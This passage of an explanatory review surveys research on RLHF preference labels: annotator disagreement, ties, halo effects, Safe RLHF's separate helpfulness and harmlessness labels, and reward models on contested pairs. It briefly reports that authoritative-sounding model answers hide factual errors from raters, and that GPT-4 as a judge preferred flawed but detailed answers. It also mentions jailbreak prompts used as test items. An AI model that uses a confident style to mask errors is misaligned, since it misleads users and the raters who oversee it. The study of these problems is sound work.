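where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. A wide range is a sign that annotators may be using different criteria.

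They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. Because the prompts revealed which criterion applied, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. They then took 187 pairs of chatbot responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

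| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-score version, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score version, both, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The mixture was detectable in the models' scores. In the mean-and-deviation version, the text of a response accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with both. Ranking each response by a score near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile) reduced the preference for harmful responses. Learning a range did not reduce it by itself, and the ten-score version did worse than the standard model when responses were ranked by their mean score. Ranking by low scores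 suits cases where a low score means harm. In the boiling-water pair, it might penalize A just because some annotators want strict accuracy, even if most readers would be better off with the cooking advice.

The method also has to assume how scores vary, because choices alone don't determine this, as the 50–50 example shows. Its formula treats the scores of two responses as independent, although people who like one detailed answer may well like another. Pairwise labels aren't enough to test this assumption. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, when values follow a normal distribution, choices between two options don't determine how those values are correlated. The paper instead uses data in which people choose the best of three options.

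### Conflict and indifference

A single annotator can also have strong reasons for preferring each response. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) calls this conflict and distinguishes it from indifference, where she has no strong reason for preferring either. The paper's model totals the weighted evidence for each option separately. She is indifferent if the sum of the two totals is below a threshold. She is in conflict if the sum reaches the threshold but the gap between the totals is too small a fraction of it.

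Suppose all three attributes run from 0 to 5 and have equal weight, and rescale the differences so that the largest possible one is 1. For the boiling-water pair, the evidence is 0.27 for A and 0.20 for B. The sum is 0.47 and the gap is 0.07, or one-seventh of the sum. With both thresholds at 0.25, a value from the paper's simulations, the pair counts as conflict. If two responses differ only by one point of clarity, the evidence is 0.07 for one and 0 for the other, and the pair counts as indifference. The Bradley-Terry model treats these two pairs alike.

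Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and the annotator can judge each case on its own. A forced choice therefore doesn't record how much was at stake or whether the annotator felt able to decide. It can also lose priorities that concern many decisions at once. For example, someone who wants two goods shared equally between two people can't say who should get the first until she knows who gets the second. In a simple version of this case, the arguments for each person cancel exactly, and no number of separate comparisons can reveal how much she cares about equality.

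Their simulations suggest how much error might result from forcing undecided people to choose. An algorithm chose which comparisons to show 40 simulated people and tried to learn how much weight each person gave to five known features. When undecided, these people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or picked the option most like themselves. Depending on which of these they did, the learned weights were off by between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were still good on average, losing between 0.5% and 2.6% of the available value, so a model can make mostly sensible choices while misrepresenting what someone cares about. In the worst case, the decisions lost between 17% and 39%.

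Letting people report indecision helped a lot. The table gives the total error in the weights after 100 questions with both thresholds set to 0.4. The maximum possible error is 2.

| How the learner handles indecision | Error in weights |
|---|---|
| Uses reports of conflict and indifference | 0.014 |
| Forces a choice, with ideal Bradley-Terry answers | 0.16 |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 |

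A single "can't decide" button worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. Forced choices did better only when indecision was extremely common.

The triangle of weights helps explain the gain. For the boiling-water pair, an error-free report of conflict narrows the weights to a band around the dividing line, which covers about 28% of the triangle when the thresholds are 0.25. A forced-choice label of "A preferred" leaves 62.5% of the triangle. Using the conflict report requires the width of the band, but in the simulations the learner could estimate the thresholds along with the weights and still learn almost as fast.

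These results depend on known features and honest reports. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid effort, and that the benefit could be smaller if the algorithm didn't choose the questions. They do have some evidence that the indecision is real. They found signs of it, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation.

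### Ties and strength of preference

Ties and strength ratings are easier to collect, since many annotation forms already include them. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies probability targets like Cohere's, with 0.5 for a tie and perhaps 0.75 for "slightly better".

The benefit depends on one assumption, that graded labels average out to the share of people who prefer the first response. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, the assumption holds when 60% of the labels are "better" (1) and 40% are "tie" (0.5), because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Graded labels then have the same average as yes-or-no labels but less random scatter. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra scatter in yes-or-no labels can only make it easier for a model to fit noise, so graded labels are at least as good in theory.

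They tested this by training two small reward models on labels simulated from a larger one. The table shows the two models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark separate from the training data.

| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels, with ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

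Most of the gain came from adding ties. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, the differences were half a percentage point or less. A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs and varied the share of ties. With a quarter of pairs tied, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, but Llama's barely moved. With half tied, both models did slightly worse than with none. Training on ties alone failed completely, since a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

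The simulated labels satisfied the averaging assumption by design, but human labels may not. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Without that instruction, annotators are more likely to report how strongly they themselves prefer it. Suppose 60% of annotators find A slightly better (0.75 for A) and 40% find B much better (0 for A). The average is 0.45, so the model learns to favor B although most people prefer A. Such labels break the assumption, but they include some information about intensity that the Borda count lacks. A developer has to decide whether the target should be how many people prefer a response or how strongly they prefer it.

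Neither target separates conflict from indifference, since annotators can choose "tie" in both cases.

### Asking about named features

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach, asking people which example they prefer overall, which one they prefer on each feature, and which features mattered to the choice. The method assumes that the overall score is a weighted sum of separate feature scores. It also assumes that any feature a person doesn't mention was irrelevant to that choice, so swapping its values between the two examples wouldn't change the label. Each swap therefore creates an extra training pair without anyone having to label it.

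Suppose the annotator prefers A in the boiling-water pair and mentions only accuracy and completeness. The method then swaps the clarity scores, so that A trails by 1, and assumes that A still wins:

−3 w_accuracy + 3 w_completeness − w_clarity > 0

This inequality is stricter than the original and leaves 37.5% of the triangle instead of 62.5%. But if clarity did decide her choice and she didn't think to mention it, the extra pair is wrong.

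Peng and colleagues tested the method on choosing between mushrooms described by six features, such as color and smell, and between flights described by eight, such as price and number of stops. For the flights, GPT-4 identified the relevant features from people's written descriptions. In both tasks, the method learned accurate scores from fewer examples than training on overall choices alone. In the mushroom task, the advantage was largest when only a few features mattered, as expected, since more unmentioned features allow more swaps.

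They also ran a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who compared every feature took longer than those who gave only an overall choice. Those who gave an overall choice and described the important features didn't take significantly longer, but with groups this small the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Applying this to written answers is harder. A mushroom's color can change while everything else stays the same, but rewriting an answer to be less clear may also make it less complete. Peng and colleagues say this kind of swap is difficult with text. They also gave their participants a scoring rule, so the participants knew exactly which features counted, whereas an annotator comparing two chatbot answers has to work out her own reasons before she can report them.

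## Experiments that separate the overall verdict from its parts

Annotators may not be able to explain their own verdicts. Researchers can avoid relying on these explanations by asking one group of people for an overall verdict and another group for judgments of the parts, then calculating how well those judgments predict the verdict.

### Ten kinds of error and one rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had separate groups of crowdworkers judge the errors and the overall quality of 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group marked each response yes or no for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, stepping outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusal of a reasonable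 request, wrong format or length, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request (such as a summary that changes what the article says) and self-contradiction. The other group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then modeled the rating as a weighted sum:

rating = b − Σ wₖeₖ

Here eₖ is 1 if the response has error k and 0 if it doesn't, wₖ is the number of points that error costs, and b is the rating of a response with no errors. They chose the weights by Lasso regression, which in its standard form minimizes

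½ × (mean squared error) + α Σ |wₖ|

with α set to 0.01. The second term penalizes large weights and pushes small ones to exactly zero, so only errors that clearly help to predict the rating keep a weight.

Hosking and colleagues found that six of the ten error types contributed to the overall score. Refusal lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered it much less. The other four types were the rarest in the data, and the researchers don't conclude that people are indifferent to them.

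The caution is justified, because the penalty reduces the weights of rare errors much more. If error types occur independently, an error found in a fraction p of responses loses α / (p(1 − p)) from its weight. An error in 1% of responses would lose about one full point on the five-point scale, so the regression could give it a weight of zero even if people cared about it a great deal. The same calculation makes the main result more convincing. The error markers found refusals in about 2% of responses and factual errors in about 6%, so the penalty took roughly 0.5 points from refusal and 0.2 from factual errors, and refusal still ranked first.

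This doesn't settle the boiling-water pair. A's wrong boiling point is a factual error, but B's missing cooking advice doesn't fit any of the ten types. Under the instructions, even a poor attempt at an answer counted as "not a refusal", so the regression has no weight for completeness to compare with the weight for accuracy.

The 1-to-5 ratings also aren't preference labels. Annotators saw two responses side by side but never had to choose between them, and someone who gave both a 4 could still have preferred one.

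### The overall impression colors the parts

The regression treats the error marks as independent evidence about each part. Hosking and colleagues tested this assumption with an attention check that paired a normal response with one the same model had written for a different request. If the request was for how to make sloe gin, the second response might be a good answer about something else.

As expected, mismatched responses did badly on relevance and on consistency with the request. Annotators also gave them the lower overall rating more than 97% of the time. They marked mismatched responses as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often too. The factual ratings should not have gotten worse, since annotators were told to judge factual accuracy "regardless of what the request said". Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse.

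Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then judge the details to match, which psychologists call a halo effect. A more mundane possible explanation for the factual marks is that some annotators took "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question". This explains the self-contradiction marks less well, because whether a response contradicts itself doesn't depend on what the user asked.

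Checking for specific errors may also change the overall verdict. The error markers gave an overall rating too, after finishing their checks, and their ratings correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's ratings did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed people to care about the errors on it. But some of the difference could arise without priming. In this group, the same person marked the errors and gave the rating, so a bad first impression would lead them to mark more errors and give a lower rating.

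A verdict given after a checklist is a different measurement from one given without a checklist. In the NVIDIA dataset, annotators score five attributes before they choose a response, so their choices may follow those attributes more closely than a chatbot user's would.

### Confident answers get away with more errors

For their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses, using a fifth model, Llama 2 13B Chat, in place of the reference texts. They added hidden instructions to make some responses cautious or authoritative, and others simple or complex. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated overall quality, and rated how assertive and complex each response was. Because the instructions might also change how many errors a response actually contained, the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused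 the request.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

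In responses written without a hidden instruction, crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. The fraction was more than half for cautious responses and less than a tenth for authoritative ones. Crowdworkers rated the cautious responses as the least accurate of the five kinds, but the researchers found them the most accurate, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

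The 300 examples are spread over five kinds of response, so 12.5% is about 6 responses and 24.6% is about 14. That is too few to firmly establish that authoritative answers contain more errors than cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their marks aren't strictly unbiased. But neither problem is likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

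Complexity had less effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. Higher ratings correlated with both assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). A correlation can't show whether people like a response because it sounds confident or think it sounds confident because it's good. The hidden instructions help distinguish these explanations, since the cautious version got the worst ratings and the authoritative version got slightly better ratings than the baseline. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lower ratings for reasons unrelated to tone.

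Hosking and colleagues also compared models and found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak.

### Not noticing an error and not caring about it

A low weight on factual errors could mean that raters noticed the errors and forgave them, or that they never noticed them. If raters miss errors, a developer can hire experts or supply a reference answer. If raters notice errors and don't mind, better checking won't change the labels, and the developer has to decide whether to overrule the raters.

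The second experiment suggests that much of the problem is that raters don't notice errors. The crowdworkers who marked errors were told to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they still reported only a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. The people giving overall ratings had no such instruction and presumably caught even fewer.

Hosking and colleagues paid annotators £0.30 for rating a pair of responses and £0.60 for marking the pair's errors, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. The typical annotator therefore spent less than a minute and a half rating a pair, and less than three minutes checking both responses for every type of error.

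Inaccurate error marks alone can also produce a low weight. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a factual error, raters notice all of them, and each error lowers the score by one point. The error markers flag only four responses. If all four flags are correct, the flagged responses score 0.83 points lower on average than the rest, which is close to the true one-point penalty. If two of the four are false alarms, the difference falls to 0.31. The mismatched responses suggest that false alarms occur, so the regression may understate how much raters care about the errors they see.

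Some evidence suggests that a judge can notice errors and still let other qualities outweigh them, although the judge in this case was a language model. *Style Over Substance* (2023) reports that GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors above answers that were correct but short. The scores were 1,206 and 1,096 on the Elo scale used in chess, which implies that the flawed answer would win about 65% of the time. GPT-4 sometimes detected several major errors in an answer and preferred it anyway. Among the human judges, crowdworkers showed little sign of checking facts. Experts checked more, though imperfectly, and gave more ties. The scores based on each group's judgments stayed close to the starting value of 1,000, so the human results mostly show indecision.

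Newer studies of human evaluators also find missed errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged chatbot answers over three rounds and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. The density hid contradictions and factual errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed even an attention check meant to be simple and visible, while the language models Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed. The researchers had spent almost £800 on the crowdworkers, screened them beforehand, run several pilots and offered a bonus for passing the check.

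That 24% is far below the 97% success rate on Hosking and colleagues' mismatched responses, but an answer to the wrong question is much easier to spot than one false figure in an otherwise good answer. The models in the 2023 study are now old, and a current model's mistakes are probably subtler and so even harder to notice.

### A strict rule in principle, an average in practice

In some tasks, one bad part disqualifies the whole response by definition. For example, a summary is "faithful" only if the source document supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human labels of complete summaries follow this rule.

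They took four benchmarks in which each summary has a single human label, faithful or unfaithful, and had five language models judge every sentence separately. They combined the sentence judgments by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum, the strict rule, is 1 only if every sentence passes. The mean is the share of sentences that pass, so a three-sentence summary with one error scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. They then measured how well each score correlated with the human label. The correlations below use Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models.

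| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Summaries labeled faithful but flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences found unfaithful on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean did better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three of the five on the other two benchmarks. Most of the gaps are small compared with their margins of error. HaluEval, with 20,000 summaries, is the only benchmark where the gaps are statistically clear for every model.

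The minimum also has a built-in disadvantage, because one mistaken flag can make it wrong. If a model wrongly flags 10% of good sentences, it will fail 27% of flawless three-sentence summaries. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues prove how accurate the sentence judgments must be before a higher correlation with the mean counts as evidence of averaging. A human annotator checked 492 sentences, and all five models were accurate enough.

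The manual review is easier to interpret. An annotator checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful" and found that 61 were unfaithful. Missing some of these was hardly a lapse of judgment, particularly in HaluEval, where stray web-page text is a common fault in the summaries. Others contain errors that should have ruled out a "faithful" label, such as a wrong name or an invented detail.

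Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right. But an annotator who applies the strict rule and overlooks some errors would produce similar labels. If she catches each bad sentence half the time, she accepts 50% of summaries with one bad sentence, 25% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. Her acceptance rate would fall gradually as errors accumulate, as it would if she were averaging, even though she would never knowingly accept an error. Averaging can therefore describe an annotator's labels well even if she isn't averaging.

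The difference may not matter much to a developer, because a model trained on these labels learns that a mostly correct summary is usually good enough, regardless of what standard the annotators thought they were applying.

### Similar parts, different verdicts

An overall verdict can also reflect qualities that nobody measured. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared a person's annotations of ableist language with an AI system's. Participants rated the two about equally sentence by sentence. The person did slightly better at identifying ableist language in six of seven studies, and the AI did better at correcting it in six of seven. Yet when participants chose an overall favorite, 43.9% preferred the AI, 23.4% preferred the person, and 32.7% expressed no preference.

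Small advantages adding up over many sentences would not easily explain the verdict, because some favored one side and some the other. The paper suggests that the AI's annotations may have seemed more coherent, better formatted or easier to interpret as a whole. If so, no weighted sum of the sentence judgments would reproduce the verdict, because it depended on a quality of the whole set of annotations.

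A researcher can test whether one quality matters by building pairs of responses that differ mainly in that quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for structure, jargon, length and sycophancy, with 100 pairs for each and 300 participants per study. It used a separate group for vagueness because those questions needed specialist knowledge. In one published example, most people preferred an answer with specific technical details to a vague one that listed broad topics, while reward models picked the vague one. People therefore don't always prefer the answer that sounds impressive.

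### Asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately

A developer can ask annotators for separate verdicts from the start instead of breaking down an overall verdict afterwards. The usual case is a dangerous request, where a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer. Annotators might agree on both points and still disagree about which response is better overall.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected labels of this kind at Peking University. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm to decide whether it was safe. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the researchers also had responses from the project's first round labeled with a single combined preference.

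| Question | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% |
| Which response is safer? | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% |

Two annotators choosing at random would agree half the time, so these differences are bigger than they look. If every pair were equally difficult, the figures would mean annotators gave the more common answer about 81%, 79% and 74% of the time. This is what we would expect if people agree about each part but disagree about how to trade one off against the other.

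Agreement with the researchers also fell, from at least 90% with separate labels to below 80% with the combined one. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers accepted a batch of labels only if it reached 90% agreement.

The comparison of agreement between annotators also calls for caution. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related dataset made with the same two-stage method at the same university, reports agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. These figures for separate labels are about the same as Dai and colleagues' figure for combined ones. The responses and annotators may differ between the two datasets, so this doesn't refute the comparison within Safe RLHF, but it does show that agreement can vary as much between projects as between separate and combined questions.

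In BeaverTails, annotators ranking responses for harmlessness could see the safety labels from the first stage, and they always had to rank a safe response above an unsafe one. Dai and colleagues followed this method, so some of the agreement on safety may come from the rule rather than from annotators' own judgments.

Nor does separating the questions guarantee that people will keep the answers apart. Dai and colleagues found in early discussions that crowdworkers could struggle with "artificially decoupled preference dimensions", and wrote two guides to help. This is the halo effect again in another form, and it is a good reason not to treat two labels as two clean measurements. (Marks on individual passages have similar problems. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), reviewers judged only 45.3% of a sample of 108 human marks fully correct.)

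### Single and dual labels on the same pairs

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a later dataset from the same university, which is the best one for comparing the two kinds of label. It has "dual" labels, with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, and "single" labels, for which annotators weighed the two against each other. Both kinds cover the same pairs of responses, so a researcher can see how annotators resolved conflicts between the two qualities.

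Annotators saw GPT-4's recommended labels and analysis before deciding, so the labels are not purely human. Crowdworkers and the quality control team agreed 85.1% of the time, but that figure is not broken down by single and dual labels, so it can't be used to confirm that separate questions produce more agreement.

The helpfulness guidelines make accuracy the top priority. They count an answer as incorrect even if only its supplementary content is wrong. Under that rule, A should lose the comparison because its boiling point is wrong. But the guidelines also warn against omissions, and an annotator who decided that B had failed too would have to mark the pair invalid, so a strict standard can also remove mixed pairs from a dataset.

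One of the published examples suggests that safety still affects the helpfulness labels. A user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response describes a way to do it, and the other explains that bribery is illegal and suggests hiring a lawyer. The second response is labeled more harmless, as expected, but also more helpful. Perhaps the annotator thought hiring a lawyer was the more useful suggestion. Under the BeaverTails definition of helpfulness, which ignores harm, there would have been a strong argument for preferring the first response.

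The researchers tested the labels in training by fine-tuning three models, Alpaca1, Alpaca2 and Alpaca3. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model beat its starting version.

| Model | Single labels: helpfulness | Dual labels: helpfulness | Single labels: harmlessness | Dual labels: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
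| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Dual labels did better in all six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 5.9 percentage points. But the training algorithm changed along with the labels. The single-label models used ordinary RLHF with one reward model. The dual-label models used Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a "cost model" for harm, and maximizes

helpfulness reward − λ × harm cost

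The algorithm raises λ when the model's responses are too harmful on average and lowers it when they are safe enough. The cost model also learns from the safe-or-unsafe labels, which provide information that comparing two responses doesn't. The gains could therefore come from the separate verdicts, the extra safety labels, the adjustable λ, or some combination.

The BeaverTails paper reports a much larger gap, but it also compares models trained with different algorithms. GPT-4 preferred the Safe RLHF model to its starting version 85.57% of the time on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness. The figures for a model trained on combined preferences were 65.07% and 68.64%.

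Dai and colleagues provide direct evidence that the algorithm matters. They kept the separate labels but fixed λ in advance, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate values did worse than letting λ adjust. A fair test of the labels would hold the algorithm constant, for example by comparing a fixed weighted sum of the two separately trained scores with a single reward model trained on the combined verdicts.

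## Where annotators disagree with each other and with themselves

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A in the boiling-water pair and 40% choose B. Perhaps 60% always care more about the cooking advice and the rest always care more about accuracy. Or perhaps everyone is torn, and each person has a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day. If each annotator labels the pair once, the data look the same either way, and two annotators picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

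Asking the same people again separates the two cases, because annotators always repeat their choices in the first but do so only 52% of the time in the second. People who judge independently can't, on average, agree with each other more often than with themselves, so agreement between annotators is hard to interpret without knowing how often each one repeats her own choices.

### Measuring agreement

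The simplest measure is the percentage of items that get the same label from two annotators. It flatters them when one label is much more common than the other, because they will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator kept her own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

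Suppose two annotators agree on 80 of 100 pairs. If each chooses the first response in 50 pairs, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. If each chooses the first response in 90 pairs, p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. The annotators then never agree that the second response is better.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends chance-corrected scores over raw percentages, with kappa for two annotators and a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, when different people label different items. But kappa can mislead too. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time with a kappa of 0. Kappa was 0 because their labels barely varied, not because they were guessing, so it is worth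 reporting both numbers.

### How often annotators want opposite things

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) obtained individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs and marked any preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated both responses from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

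They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Both values are far below the 0.89 for NVIDIA's later, filtered dataset. The datasets differ in other ways, but the public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back.

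With four annotators, occasional mistakes could produce disagreement on 39% of pairs even if everyone had the same preferences. If each person independently chose the wrong response by mistake on 12% of pairs, about 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter. We therefore need to know why annotators disagreed, not just how often, to tell whether they want different things.

### Which disagreements involve a trade-off

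Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. The last column is this report's judgment of whether each cause involves a trade-off, based on their descriptions and examples, because they didn't classify the causes that way.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% | Usually, detail against brevity |
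| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% | Usually, depth against ease of reading |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Yes, help against caution |
| Safety-based refusals | 16% | 0% | Usually |
| Refusals over a model's abilities | 4% | 4% | Sometimes |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | Sometimes |
| Errors | 14% | 24% | Only if the annotator noticed the error |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Sometimes, but often taste |
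| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Rarely |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% | No |

The percentages add up to about 160% in each dataset because a pair can have several causes.

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. This is a mixed pair because the longer response covers more and the shorter one is quicker to read. Annotators could disagree about it without any of them finding the choice difficult, since one may simply like long answers and another short ones.

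Annotators can disagree because a request is ambiguous, even when there is no trade-off to weigh. A HelpSteer2 user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to the database program PostgreSQL. One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Each could be right under one reading of the request. Resolving the disagreement takes a clearer prompt or a model that asks what the user meant, because information about people's priorities wouldn't show which reading the user intended.

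The boiling-water pair belongs under errors, a category in which Zhang and colleagues include both errors that annotators missed and errors they weighed differently.

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, with factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influencing over 75% of them. This is plausible, but it relies on researchers reading the pairs and inferring what the annotators were thinking. A difference in length is easier to notice than a wrong boiling point, so this method probably undercounts errors that annotators missed. When three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappas for choosing exactly the same set of causes were only 0.59 and 0.58.

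### How reward models score contested pairs

If annotators are evenly split, a reward model should give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they often score one response clearly higher anyway. A model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most of them called it a tie. The gap was 1.22 points on pairs where annotators' preferences diverged, and 1.34 where there were significant preferences for each response.

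For this model, the gap on diverging pairs is about halfway between the gap on agreed preferences and the gap on ties, although the paper describes the gaps on diverging and agreed pairs as similar. The gap also grows as the disagreement gets stronger, when it should shrink.

The next table shows how well different models detect strongly contested pairs. The detection score is the chance that a model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is low partly because the test uses every annotator's label, and no model can match all the labels on a pair when annotators contradict each other.

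| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and deviation, winners only | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and deviation, with ties and strength | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
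| Predicts the spread of 1-to-5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Training on every label instead of the majority vote didn't help the Bradley-Terry models. The models in the third and fourth rows both learn a mean and a deviation for each response. The third row's model uses the method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and strength of preference. The fourth row's model trains on how many annotators called the pair a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. This raised accuracy to the level of the standard models and improved detection, though a score of 0.62 still means many mistakes.

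Replacing the reward model with a language model as judge doesn't solve the problem. In the study, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

### Asking the same person twice

Neither dataset shows whether annotators would repeat their own choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten participants came back three days later and rejudged 75 of the pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

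When annotators judged the pairs a second time, they preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so for 34 of the 46 preferences they had first called "much better" and 17 of the 29 they had first called "slightly better". That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

We would expect someone who picks her usual favorite 80% of the time to repeat her choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People choosing between the most difficult lotteries in Shubatt and Yang's experiments were about as consistent. If ordinary preference labels are this unstable, much of the disagreement between annotators could come from people who would themselves choose differently if asked again.

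How consistent annotators are with themselves depends on the task. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), by contrast, people rating how similar two responses were gave very stable answers, even after a long delay and with the responses in reverse order.

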